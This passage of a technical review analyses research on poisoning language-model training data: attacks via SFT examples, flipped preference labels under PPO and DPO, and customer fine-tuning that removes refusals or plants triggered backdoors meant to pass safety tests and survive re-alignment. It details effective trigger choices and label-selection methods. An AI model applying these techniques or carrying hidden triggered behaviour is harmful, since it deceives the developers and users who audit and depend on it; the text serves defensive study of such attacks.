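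The 64% to 72% range combines two attacks, and only one of them clearly worked. In the code attack, the models inserted the line into 64.5% to 71.5% of answers about Python and at most 1.5% of answers on comparison topics. The Python rate is well above the 39.6% in the original paper, but this does not show that newer models are more vulnerable, because the tests differed. The new test used ordinary requests for Python help, while the original used unfinished programs, which that paper had identified as a source of difficulty.

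The other attack was meant to make the models negative about Biden, but none of the three gave any negative answers, and 69.5% to 71.5% of their answers were positive. Li and colleagues describe this as a successful change of opinion in the wrong direction. They suggest that GPT-5.1, which wrote the new poisoned answers, may have made them less negative than the older OpenAI model did, or may have judged sentiment differently from the original judge.

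The poison may not have changed the models' sentiment towards Biden at all. The clean Alpaca model in the original paper already gave positive answers about him 82.5% of the time, so 70% could be ordinary behaviour or even a slight shift towards neutral. The replication reports almost no positive answers on comparison topics, which might suggest an effect specific to Biden, but this doesn't show how a clean model would have answered questions about him. Training one clean model and having the same judge score both its answers and the poisoned training examples could settle the matter with fairly little work. Until then, the safest reading is that the replication reproduced the code attack but not the sentiment attack.

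### Why this setup favours the attacker

In these experiments, the poisoned run is often the model's only instruction training. The base model has no established way of answering a user, and the poisoned examples may be the only ones it sees on the attacker's topic. Alpaca has only seven instructions that mention Biden, so when Yan and colleagues added 520 poisoned examples, nearly everything the model learned about answering questions about him came from the attacker.

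They also measured what happens when clean examples compete with the poison. With 260 poisoned examples, or 0.5% of the dataset, they added increasing numbers of clean ones on the same topic. If $p$ is the number of poisoned examples on the topic and $c$ the number of clean ones, the attacker's share of the topic is

$$q = \frac{p}{p+c}.$$

The table gives $q$ next to their results. It leaves out the seven Biden instructions already in Alpaca, which barely change it.

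| Clean on-topic examples, as a share of the dataset | Attacker's share of the topic, $q$ | Negative answers about Biden | Code answers altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 44.5% | 29.3% |
| 0.25% | 67% | 29.0% | 17.1% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 21.5% | 14.0% |
| 0.75% | 40% | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| 1.0% | 33% | 13.0% | 1.2% |

Negative answers fall roughly in proportion to $q$. When the attacker writes half the examples on the topic, the attack is about half as effective. The code attack weakens even faster and almost disappears when clean examples outnumber poisoned ones by two to one. The amount of poison is the same in every row, so an experiment that reports only the poisoning rate leaves out much of what determines the result.

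This can be reconciled with *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which found that adding clean data during fine-tuning made little difference. The clean data it varied consisted of harmless instructions, while the poison consisted of harmful questions. The number of clean harmful questions always equalled the number of poisoned ones, so their ratio stayed the same as the dataset grew. The attack also used a trigger phrase, and when a phrase never occurs in clean data, no clean examples teach the model a different response to it. A larger dataset should therefore give some protection against attacks triggered by common topics and much less against attacks triggered by rare phrases.

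A large developer's SFT data would dilute a topic attack considerably. Alpaca has 131 instructions about Python, or 0.25% of its data. At the same proportion, a dataset the size of OLMo 3's, with 2.15 million prompts, would have about 5,400, and 520 poisoned examples would make up less than 9% of the Python examples. Modern datasets probably contain a larger share of code than Alpaca, which would dilute the poison further.

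Repeating the poisoned examples can also raise the measured attack success rate (ASR). Wan and colleagues trained for ten epochs, so the model saw every poisoned example ten times. When they stopped after two, the ASR was 21.4% instead of 92.8%, while accuracy on ordinary inputs was only 4.5% lower. Poisoned examples are unusual and take longer to learn than the main task. AutoPoison and Virtual Prompt Injection trained 7B models for three epochs, so repetition is less of a concern for their results.

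The experiments also stop after instruction training, while a commercial developer would usually continue with further training. Wan and colleagues mention in a footnote that developers had begun to add reinforcement learning from human feedback after this stage, but they don't study it. That was reasonable in 2023, when training for many open models ended with SFT. However, clean preference training can remove much of a backdoor planted during SFT.

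How much of the poisoned behaviour preference training removes may depend on whether the judge gives that behaviour lower scores. GPT-4 scored a 1.3B model trained on the brand-name poison at 2.14 out of 10 on a general test, against 2.03 for the clean version, so a similar judge would not favour answers without the brand. The slanted answers about Biden scored 5.3 for quality, against 7.3 for the clean model's answers. Preference training with that kind of judge would push against the slant, but only if the preference data included questions about Biden.

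### Which developers the results describe

This setup matches what a small team does when it downloads a public dataset, fine-tunes a base model on it and releases the result. Yan and colleagues followed the same steps with Alpaca's public dataset and official training script, so their 44.5% is a realistic estimate of what such a team would have faced in 2023 if 1% of the dataset had been poisoned. The setup also fits a company that trains a pretrained model to sort customer comments or flag abuse, because such a model may never go through preference training. The results from Wan and colleagues are more relevant to that company than to a chatbot maker.

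The match is worse if the team starts from a model that already follows instructions. Yan and colleagues briefly tried the Biden attack on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and got 29% negative answers, against 0.5% for a clean model. The attack still worked, though less well than in the Llama experiment. We can't tell how much the earlier training weakened it, because the model and the training method both differed.

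These attacks would probably succeed less often at a large laboratory than in the published experiments. A large laboratory has SFT data that covers most common topics many times over, may replace or filter the answers, and trains the model further before release. Each of these weakens at least some of the attacks.

Specialised data could be an exception. If a laboratory hires one supplier to write all its examples on a narrow subject, such as tax law in a small country, that supplier provides nearly all the data on the subject, however large the whole dataset is. A dishonest supplier would then face as little competing data as the attacker did in the Alpaca experiments. Later training stages might do little to counter the poisoning unless someone else had written preference data on the same subject.

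## Poisoning vendor preference data midway through training

Someone who supplies preference data may control only which of two answers is labeled better, while someone who writes SFT examples controls the text a model will imitate. Under PPO, the preference labels train the chat model only indirectly. Poisoning preference data should therefore be harder than poisoning SFT data, though experiments differ a good deal on how much harder.

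### Who could corrupt the labels

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an attacker who works as an annotator. They modelled the job on the one used to collect HH-RLHF, in which a single person wrote a prompt, saw two answers from a model and marked the better one. That person could add a trigger to a harmful prompt and then choose the more harmful answer, but could not write the answers. A lone annotator could not do both if different people wrote the prompts and compared the answers. Anthropic did not explore this split because a single annotator per prompt already gave good results.

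Users who rate answers in a chat product are in a similar position, since they also write their own prompts. A single user would supply only a tiny share of the ratings, so an attacker would probably need many accounts.

However, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, argue that annotators can typically change only the rankings, not the prompts. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, call trigger attacks less practical for the same reason. Attacks that only change rankings are much harder. Pathmanathan and colleagues estimated that an attacker who flips labels without adding a trigger might have to corrupt 25% of the dataset to make the model harmful, even after picking the most effective pairs.

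A vendor that delivers a whole batch has more power than any of its workers. It sees every pair, can choose which labels to flip, and may write the prompts and answers as well. The publisher of a public dataset has the same freedom. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao et al., 2024) assumes an attacker who adds new pairs to a public collection. Developers often use such collections because hiring annotators is expensive.

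The researchers argue that these attackers should be taken seriously because of how developers collect preferences, not because a vendor is known to have sabotaged data. All their experiments simulate the attacker by altering a public dataset.

It is also hard to say how much of a current commercial pipeline an outside annotator could reach, because laboratories publish little about where their labels come from. An outside annotator could reach almost none of OLMo 3's pipeline, which has no human annotators. An outsider who got a prompt into that pipeline could include a trigger but couldn't make the judge model prefer the worse answer, though the company that supplies the judge could. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) note in *POISONBENCH* that developers usually lack a full record of how their preference data was produced, whether by people or by a proprietary model.

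### From a false label to a changed answer

Under PPO, a flipped label can change the chat model's answers only if the reward model learns that the trigger reverses the usual preference and the developer then runs PPO on prompts that contain the trigger. Rando and Tramèr assume that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts, as Anthropic suggested. If the developer used fresh prompts instead, the trigger would never appear, so the poisoned reward model would not reward harmful answers to prompts containing it.

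Next, the chat model must write a harmful answer to one of those prompts, because PPO only scores text that the model produces. The attacker can't supply this answer or label it. Finally, the extra reward must be large enough to outweigh the KL penalty.

DPO removes most of these obstacles. The trigger, the harmful answer and the false label are all in one training example, so the chat model learns from that answer even if it would never have written it. DPO is still less direct than SFT, because SFT raises the probability of the attacker's text, while DPO only raises it relative to that of the rejected answer.

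### How much poison a reward model and a chat model need

Rando and Tramèr began with pretrained Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters and ran SFT on the preferred answers in HH-RLHF. They poisoned a random share of the 42,537 conversations in the dataset's harmlessness section by adding a trigger to each prompt and swapping the labels. For simplicity, they usually included the poisoned conversations in the SFT data too, but they state that the attack also works with clean SFT data.

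The table shows how often the resulting reward models gave the safer of two answers the higher score when the trigger was present.

| Share of conversations poisoned | 7B reward model | 13B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

Without the trigger, accuracy stayed near its original level in every case, so an ordinary test of the reward model would not have revealed the backdoor.

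Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, was enough to compromise the reward model, but changing the chat model took much more. After one epoch of PPO, it showed the backdoor only when at least 5% of the data was poisoned, and the backdoor was stronger at 10%. The threshold was about the same for both model sizes.

The reward model's accuracies make the tenfold gap look less surprising. A 7B reward model that reversed all its clean judgments would score 26.7% with the trigger, meaning it would prefer the harmful answer 73.3% of the time. At 5% poisoning, the model comes close to this. At 0.5%, it prefers the harmful answer only 57.5% of the time, which is closer to indecision than to reversal. Rando and Tramèr also found that the reward model's wrong judgments became more confident as they added poison. PPO responds to the size of the reward difference, so a reward model that only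 slightly prefers harmful answers gives the chat model a weak training signal toward them. The trigger also appears in only one PPO prompt out of 200 at the lower rate, compared with one out of 20 at the higher rate.

More training can partly make up for less poisoned data. With 3% of the data poisoned, the attack worked after two epochs of PPO, but not as well as it did with 5% poisoned after one epoch. One epoch was enough at 3% if all the poisoned prompts were about murder, although that backdoor didn't extend far beyond that topic.

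The 5% threshold affects who could carry out the attack. In this dataset, 5% is about 2,100 conversations. An annotator acting alone would have to label that many, which is one person's share of the work in a team of 20 who split it equally. A vendor that supplies the whole batch could easily poison that many. It isn't clear whether an attacker would also need to poison 5% of a larger dataset. Rando and Tramèr never changed the dataset's size, so the share and the number of poisoned conversations always rose together.

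The researchers generated answers to 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and had an unpoisoned reward model score how harmful they were. The scores show that triggered answers became more harmful, but not what fraction of harmful requests the model fulfilled. So the threshold isn't a success rate either, and we can't compare this result with a 90% ASR from an SFT experiment.

The models were also rather crude chatbots. In the published samples, the unpoisoned 7B model answers several harmful requests with "Sorry, what?", and models trained on 10% poison often answer harmful requests without the trigger with only an ellipsis. A reward model for harmlessness may well score an ellipsis highly, so the finding that the models remained safe without the trigger is little evidence that they remained useful. Users would also quickly notice such replies.

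### Behaviours that the model already samples

If the chat model has to produce the behaviour before PPO can reward it, common behaviours should be easier to plant than rare ones. Wang and colleagues' results fit this. Their attack, RankPoison, makes answers longer, which costs money when a service charges by the token. They ran SFT on a pretrained 7B Llama with Alpaca's data, flipped 5% of the labels in a publicly available safety dataset, trained a reward model on the result and then ran PPO.

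The reward model changed only slightly. It favoured the longer of two answers 50.2% of the time, up from 41.5% for the clean version, so even after poisoning it had no general preference for length. But the chat model's average answer grew from 63 tokens to 86, and it gave a longer answer than the clean model on 73.1% of prompts. This is probably because answers always vary in length, so PPO can reinforce longer ones on every prompt, whereas a model that has learned to avoid harmful answers rarely produces any to reinforce.

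This experiment also shows the value of choosing which labels to flip. RankPoison picks pairs in which the rejected answer is much longer but a clean reward model scores both answers about equally. Flipping these labels teaches the model to write longer answers without teaching it much about safety. When Wang and colleagues flipped 5% at random among pairs whose rejected answer was longer, only 57.1% of answers became longer, and the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 13.7%, compared with 9.9% under RankPoison. A vendor can search the whole dataset for suitable pairs, unlike an annotator who labels a few hundred.

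A second version of the attack used questions starting with "How" as the trigger. The poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean one to 70.2% of these questions and to 54.4% of other prompts. The difference of about 16 points measures the backdoor better than the 70.2% alone.

Brand mentions are much rarer than long answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues wanted a model to mention one of six targets, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or refugees, in a positive or negative way. They added poisoned pairs amounting to 1% of a dataset built from Reddit votes and 4.6% of the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They also helped the attack at an earlier stage by putting the poisoned answers into the SFT data.

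They trained versions of FLAN-T5 with Best-of-N instead of PPO. In Best-of-N, the model writes 32 answers to each prompt and trains on the one the reward model scores highest. In most cases, one round at least doubled the frequency of the wanted mentions, and further rounds generally raised it more.

The poisoned SFT data probably mattered because the reward model can select an answer containing the target only if the chat model generates one. The clean models for which Fu and colleagues published counts mentioned Starbucks at most three times in 8,552 answers. At that rate, only about 1% of sets of 32 answers would contain a mention. In the HH-RLHF experiment, 2.3% of the SFT examples contained the target, and a model that copied this rate would mention it at least once in about half of its sets of 32. This fits the finding by Baumgärtner and colleagues that the attack weakens when the developer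 trains the chat model and the reward model on separate data.

Their reward-model results should also be compared with a clean baseline. The poisoned models preferred an answer with the attacker's desired mention over the dataset's own preferred answer between 80.4% and 95.2% of the time. For HH-RLHF, the clean rates were 30.5% for positive mentions and 13.9% for negative ones, so the poison had a large effect. On the Reddit data, a clean reward model already chose the attacker's answer 62.1% and 67.4% of the time. A Google language model wrote the poisoned answers, which may simply have been better written than the Reddit comments.

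### Does DPO need less poison?

Pathmanathan and colleagues used the same harmlessness data to attack DPO and reported that 0.5% poison was enough, against at least 4% for PPO. But the 0.5% applies only when the attacker chooses the pairs very carefully. With random pairs, DPO also needed about 4% to 5%, so removing the reward model did not by itself noticeably reduce the amount of poison required.

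(Even this comparison is loose. The PPO figure comes mainly from Rando and Tramèr, who trained for one epoch, while the DPO models trained for two to five.)

The selection method uses a weight that appears in the gradient of the DPO loss. For each pair, the size of the push depends on

$$w = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^-) - \hat r(x,y^+)\big), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

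The quantity $\hat r$ measures how much more likely the answer has become since DPO began, and it acts as the model's reward score. A pair's weight is near 0 when the model ranks it correctly by a wide margin and near 1 when the model ranks it wrongly by a wide margin. If a model trained on clean data scores the better answer 3 points higher, the correctly labeled pair has a weight of 0.05. If an attacker swaps the labels, the weight rises to 0.95, and the pair pushes the model strongly against what it learns from the rest of the data. The attacker first trains a model on clean data, then finds the pairs with the widest margins and flips their labels.

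To find these pairs, the attacker needs the full dataset and a copy of the developer's starting model. A vendor may have the data but would rarely have the model. A substitute model doesn't always help, because the most influential pairs differ between models. In the top 0.5%, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of their pairs, and Llama 2 7B shared almost none with either. The 0.5% result therefore applies better to an attack by an insider, or an attack on a developer who starts from public weights, than to an attack by an ordinary vendor.

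It also depends on a long training run. Pathmanathan and colleagues used GPT-4 to rate, from 1 to 5, how harmful the Llama model's triggered answers were.

| Poison | After two epochs | After five epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, random pairs | 1.99 | 2.26 |
| 0.5%, selected pairs | 2.09 | 3.42 |
| 4%, random pairs | 2.45 | 3.43 |
| 4%, selected pairs | 4.18 | 4.24 |

After five epochs, poisoning a selected 0.5% of the data matched poisoning a random 4%. After two epochs, selected poison was barely distinguishable on this scale from the same amount of random poison, though a reward model's scores did show a difference. A developer who ran DPO for only one or two epochs would be at less risk than the five-epoch result suggests. A smaller $\beta$ would raise the risk, since it lets the model move further from its starting point.

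Selected pairs may also be easier to find than random ones. Discarding the 10% of training examples with the lowest loss removed about 60% of the selected poison but little of the random poison. Discarding the 10% with the highest loss missed most of both kinds.

### The same attack on 22 models

In the PoisonBench benchmark, Fu and colleagues show how much the outcome of the same attack can vary. They trained 22 models of up to 32 billion parameters with SFT on clean data, then with DPO on a version of HH-RLHF in which 3% of the pairs were poisoned. In a poisoned pair, the prompt ends with a trigger phrase and the preferred answer mentions Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. They scored each attack by how often the poisoned model mentioned the target after the trigger, minus a clean model's rate. Clean models hardly ever mention these targets, so the score is close to an ordinary ASR.

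Averaged over the four targets, success ranged from 0.7% for a 9B Yi model to 81.9% for a 14B Qwen model. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others. Success also varied widely by target within a single model. The poisoned Llama 3 8B mentioned Trump 86.1% of the time and Tesla 5.6% of the time.

Llama 3's vulnerability to the Tesla attack depended heavily on the trigger. The standard trigger, an everyday question that could come at the end of almost any prompt, succeeded 5.6% of the time. When Fu and colleagues replaced it with a single out-of-place word, success rose to 96.6%. Clean pairs probably counteract the poisoning when the trigger is an everyday question, as clean examples did with the topic triggers in the Alpaca experiments, but not when it is an odd word. A low attack success rate in this setup can therefore reflect a poor choice of trigger more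 than a robust model.

The amount of poison matters just as much. If $r$ is the share of poisoned pairs and $f$ the share of triggered answers that mention Tesla, the curve that Fu and colleagues fitted for Llama 3 is

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41.$$

This gives about 0.1% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, 4% at 3%, and 79% at 5%. For this target, the curve is nearly flat at low rates and then climbs steeply, which suggests the reverse of their conclusion that even minimal poison can substantially change a model. The fit is good here but poorer for Trump, where it gives impossible values above 100% at a rate of 3%, so the curve shouldn't be taken as a general law. It does show that a benchmark run only at 3% can place two models far apart when one would need just a little more poison to match the other.

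The same benchmark includes a second attack that makes answers worse instead of adding a name. Fu and colleagues flipped labels in 5% of another preference dataset, choosing pairs that differed on one quality but were similar overall. With the trigger present, the helpfulness score of Llama 3 8B fell from 63.7 to about 16, while its honesty score fell by only 7 points. Keeping only the 10% of the data that a quality filter rated best reduced the fall in helpfulness from 48 points to 8. This may be practical for a developer with far more data than it needs, but few have enough human labels to discard nine tenths of them.

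### Learning a preference without producing the answer

The preference experiment by Wu and colleagues shows that a model can learn the poisoned comparisons almost perfectly and still rarely do what the attacker wants. They started from two public models trained with SFT on HH-RLHF, Pythia 2.8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and ran one epoch of DPO with 10% poisoned pairs. The trigger was any question about AI. In each poisoned pair, the preferred answer was negative about AI and the rejected one gave similar information without the criticism.

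To test what the models had learned, Wu and colleagues compared the log-probabilities of the two answers,

$$m(x) = \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x).$$

A positive value means that the model finds the attacker's preferred answer more likely than the rejected one.

| Model | Poisoned training pairs with $m > 0$, before and after DPO | Negative answers on new AI prompts, before and after DPO |
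|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 6.5%, then 98.7% | 1%, then 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.3%, then 99.6% | 1%, then 7% |

One explanation, which the researchers favour, is that DPO only trains a comparison. Suppose a model gives a negative answer 1% of the time, a neutral answer like the rejected one 30% of the time, and something else on the other 69%. If training cuts the neutral kind to 0.5% and leaves the negative kind at 1%, the model now prefers negative answers to neutral ones, but still produces them only 1% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

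Memorisation could also explain the results. The researchers measured the comparisons on the training pairs but the ASR on new prompts, so the models may have learned those particular pairs without learning a general rule about AI. Measuring $m$ on new pairs would help tell the two explanations apart. If $m$ were positive there too, the relative loss would be the better explanation.

DPO with 3% poison took some PoisonBench models above 80%, so this experiment doesn't show that DPO resists poisoning in general. The inserted names may be easier to learn because the model only has to add one word after a fixed phrase, whereas a negative attitude to AI has to appear in different words each time and the model has to recognise the topic. The experiment does show that only the chat model's own answers can establish whether an attack worked, because neither a poisoned reward model nor a well-learned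 preference is enough.

### The same behaviour planted at two stages

In an appendix, Fu and colleagues planted the same brand and political mentions through SFT data instead of preference data. This is one of the few direct comparisons between two pipeline positions. The figures below are averages over the four targets.

| Model | Poison in preference data | Poison in SFT data |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 3.6% | 86.4% |
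| Llama 3 8B | 42.5% | 95.3% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 81.9% | 96.7% |

The three models seemed to differ enormously when trained on poisoned preference data, but poisoned SFT data affected all of them strongly. Phi-2's low score therefore means that it learned little from the poisoned comparisons, not that it is hard to backdoor.

The SFT results for Trump look suspicious because attack success and a separate score for normal behaviour match exactly in all three models. One was probably copied over the other. Leaving out Trump barely changes Phi-2's averages, which become 4.3% and 86.4%.

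More importantly, Fu and colleagues don't state whether the models went through clean preference training after the poisoned SFT, or what share of the SFT data they poisoned. If they tested the models straight after SFT, each attack came in the last stage of training. The table would then show how easily a model learns from each kind of data, but not which attack would leave more of a backdoor in a finished product. If clean DPO followed, 86.4% would be the ASR at the end of the pipeline, which is much more worrying. The appendix fits either reading, so the comparison can't be used as evidence that a backdoor from SFT survives later training.

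The advantage of SFT may also depend on the behaviour the attacker wants. Rando and Tramèr trained 7B models with SFT alone on datasets with 5% and 10% poison. Their PPO attack had worked at these rates, but the SFT backdoor did not generalise to new harmful requests. They credit PPO with making the backdoor generalise. In these experiments, SFT worked better for inserting a name, while PPO worked better for unlocking harmful answers in general.

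### Which choices raise the measured success and which lower it

Several choices in these experiments favour the attacker. The amount of poison is usually 3% to 10%, which is plausible for a vendor but not for one annotator or a typical user. Most of the poisoned labels also enter training without a second person checking them. Checking wouldn't catch everything, because honest annotators often disagree, and a clean reward model matches only about 73% of the labels in the harmlessness data. But if a developer had several independent people label each pair, they could outvote a lone attacker.

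The choice of starting model matters most when the attack aims to produce harmful answers. A model that has had SFT on Alpaca or HH-RLHF probably refuses less reliably than a laboratory's own model at the same stage, because laboratories often include safety examples in their SFT data. It will therefore produce harmful answers more often during PPO, which gives the poisoned reward model more to reinforce and raises the attack's measured success. The starting model should matter much less when the attack aims for longer answers or brand mentions.

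Experiments that stop after preference training have a similar bias, again mainly for backdoors that unlock harmful answers. Later training is less likely to remove poisoning that makes the model mention a brand favourably.

An experiment can underestimate or overestimate the effect of poisoned preference data, depending on whether the SFT data is also poisoned. Fu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues poisoned only the preference data, which is fair if the vendor supplies nothing else. If the same vendor also wrote SFT examples, their results would be too low, because the two sets of poison can reinforce each other. Rando and Tramèr poisoned both stages in their main experiments, as did Baumgärtner and colleagues, so these results are likely to be too high for a vendor who can reach only the preference labels.

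Using an old dataset probably makes the attack look weaker than it would be in practice. The answers in HH-RLHF came from Anthropic's models, not from the Llama or Qwen model in the experiment. A working annotator usually compares answers from the developer's own model, so a false label would reward something that model is already likely to write. The annotator could also try different prompts until the model produced a harmful answer to mark as preferred. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their attack might behave differently with fresh data, which was too expensive to collect.

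The published results probably overstate the risk from a lone annotator trying to unlock harmful answers, since the attacker would struggle to supply enough poison and later training could undo some of the damage. They may be about right, or even understate the risk, for a vendor that wants to promote a product. Such a vendor can supply 5% of the pairs, choose an effective trigger and write answers that look good to anyone who checks them.

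## Poisoning an aligned chat model in a customer's final fine-tune

Many developers let customers train a finished chat model further. Some customers download the weights and train the model themselves. Others upload a file of examples to the provider, which trains the model and gives them access to the result but not to its weights. No later training is likely to remove poison that enters at this stage.

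### A dishonest customer or a poisoned dataset

Sometimes the attacker is the customer, who writes the whole training file, chooses how many times the model sees it, and can test the result and try again. The people at risk are those the customer later harms with the model's help. A customer who has downloaded the weights can train the refusals away without a trigger, while one using a provider's service needs a trigger only to hide the change from the provider's tests.

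An honest customer can also end up with a poisoned model by training on a dataset that somebody else has corrupted. The attacker controls only some of the examples, doesn't know what else the customer will add or how long the training will run, and can't check the result. The victims are the customer and its users. Here the bad behaviour has to stay hidden when the customer tests the model. The attacker can hide it behind a trigger or choose a behaviour that few people would test for, such as a slant on one political topic.

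These attackers would probably want different things from the model. Harmful answers are useful to a dishonest customer. Someone poisoning a public dataset seems to have little reason to seek harmful answers from another person's model, since they could fine-tune an open model themselves. Insecure code or praise for a product would be a more sensible goal for them. Most experiments on chat models measure harmful answers, so they are more relevant to dishonest customers than to poisoned datasets.

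### How few examples undo a model's refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, studied both dishonest customers and honest ones with clean data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama 2 7B Chat on their own machines, then gave each model 330 requests that break Meta's or OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

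| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2 7B Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8%, then 88.8% | 0.3%, then 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8%, then 91.8% | 0.3%, then 80.0% |
| 10 examples of an obedient persona, with no harmful content | 0%, then 87.3% | 0%, then 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5%, then 31.8% | 0.3%, then 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5%, then 23.9% | 0.6%, then 12.1% |

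(The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instruction to the model.)

Training on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 with OpenAI's service, and for Llama it took five weight updates. Qi and colleagues conclude that safety training makes fairly superficial changes to a model. The fine-tuned models answer harmful requests from anyone who asks, without a backdoor trigger, so a provider that tested them would see the problem at once.

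The Alpaca and Dolly results matter for designing poisoning experiments because training on these unpoisoned datasets for just one epoch made both models noticeably less safe. The paper suggests that the model may forget some of its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful works against training it to be harmless. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally reduced safety further. Li and colleagues also found that harmless examples can make instruct models less safe.

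If researchers poison a dataset like Alpaca and compare the fine-tuned model only with the original chat model, they will blame the poison for harm that the clean examples caused. They also need to compare it with a model fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. In experiments with a trigger, the rate of harmful responses to prompts without the trigger partly serves as this baseline.

Qi and colleagues also built a backdoor. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer 100 harmful requests that contained a three-word trigger and to refuse 100 that did not. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 4.2% of harmful requests without the trigger, close to the original model's 1.8%, so a safety test without the trigger would have found little wrong. When the trigger was added to the same requests, the rate rose to 63.3%.

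Another result in the same paper helps explain why this works. When the researchers mixed 100 harmful examples with 100 refusals and used no trigger, the harmfulness rate was only 23.0%. The model saw some harmful requests answered and others refused, with nothing to tell them apart, and it mostly learned to refuse. A trigger lets the model learn to answer harmful requests when the trigger is present and refuse them otherwise. Adding refusals to a customer's file, which some researchers propose as a defence, may therefore protect much less against a backdoor than against openly harmful data.

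### A backdoor that survives further safety training

Cao, Cao and Chen (2023), in *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, wanted a backdoor that would pass a safety test and survive an attempt at repair. Their attack, BackdoorUnalign, starts from GPT-3.5 Turbo and from Llama 2 Chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They took 20 harmful requests and trained the model to comply when a trigger was present and refuse when it was absent. In the main version, they added 400 ordinary conversations.

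They attempted the repair by fine-tuning the model again on 20 refusals, plus 400 ordinary conversations for Llama. They ran this "re-alignment" at three strengths, set by the number of epochs. The table gives results on 300 harmful requests that were not in the training data.

| Model | Refusals without the trigger, before and after poisoning | ASR | ASR after medium re-alignment | ASR after the strongest re-alignment |
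|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 100%, then 100% | 96.3% | 92% | 25.3% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 99.7%, then 99.3% | 99% | 91% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85.3%, then 100% | 96% | 81.7% | 72% |

Without the trigger, the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo refused more harmful requests than the original, so a simple safety test would have rated it safer. The poisoned 7B Llama was easier to detect because its refusals on another test of 50 requests fell from 98% to 82%, which could have alerted someone who compared it with the original.

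The triggers that persisted through re-alignment were longer than the request itself. With a short trigger, the initial ASR was often just as high, but medium re-alignment cut it to less than 15% in every model on the same 300 requests. Cao and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' internal activations. With a short trigger, the activations for a triggered request stay close to those for the plain request, so training the model to refuse plain requests also changes its response to triggered ones. With a long trigger, the activations are closer to those for the trigger alone, so the same training has less effect on the response. This fits the results, but it doesn't prove that the similarity between activations caused the persistence.

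Stronger re-alignment weakens the backdoor further but damages the model. The 13B Llama's score on MT-Bench, a general conversation test marked out of 10, was 6.65 originally, 6.05 after poisoning and 4.98 after the strongest re-alignment. Some of the first drop may come from fine-tuning in general rather than the poison.

Cao and colleagues assume an attacker who builds the entire dataset and wants the model to pass an audit so that it can be published. This attacker is like a dishonest customer who passes the model on, and a careful recipient might try the re-alignment. If the customer keeps the model, nobody is likely to repair it, so the relevant figure is the ASR of 96% or more straight after fine-tuning.

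### The number of poisoned examples matters more than their share

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* varies the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately to test whether the clean examples in a customer's large dataset would dilute any poison.

The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 2,000 harmful questions based on an existing test set. They discarded every question that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not refuse, and removed training questions that resembled the test questions. They collected refusals from Llama itself and harmful answers from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had been made to ignore its safety training. Each fine-tuning dataset then had three parts. If $n$ is the total number of examples and $n_{\text{harmless}}$ the number of ordinary instructions, then

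$$n_{\text{poisoned}} = n_{\text{refused}} = \frac{n - n_{\text{harmless}}}{2}.$$

A poisoned example pairs a harmful question and a trigger with a harmful answer. Refused examples omit the trigger and answer the harmful question with a refusal. The number of ordinary instructions ranged from 1,000 to 100,000. The researchers trained the model on each example once, in random order, and repeated each setting five times. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the finished model had complied.

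The attack success rate rose with the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when the researchers used a hundred times as much clean data. The model kept refusing harmful questions that lacked the trigger. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern, though it needed more poisoned examples. The researchers filtered the questions again for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so that it too had refused all of them before fine-tuning.

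They also taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the ASR passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest, so reporting only the percentage would make the same attack look a hundred times harder or easier, depending on the dataset's size.

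The team fitted formulas to its fine-tuning results and found that the number of poisoned examples needed for a given ASR grows roughly as $\log \log n$. If that number were exactly proportional to $\log \log n$, increasing $n$ from 1,000 to 100,000 examples would raise it by only about a quarter. The team warns that other formulas would fit nearly as well over this range.

The learning rate made a bigger difference. With 1,000 examples in the German experiment, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90 as the learning-rate setting fell from 16 to 1. Poisoning Llama also took more examples at lower learning rates. The number needed is therefore "near-constant" across dataset sizes only when the training settings are held fixed. Someone who poisons a public dataset can't choose those settings, so they would have to include enough poisoned examples to work even if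 a customer uses a low learning rate.

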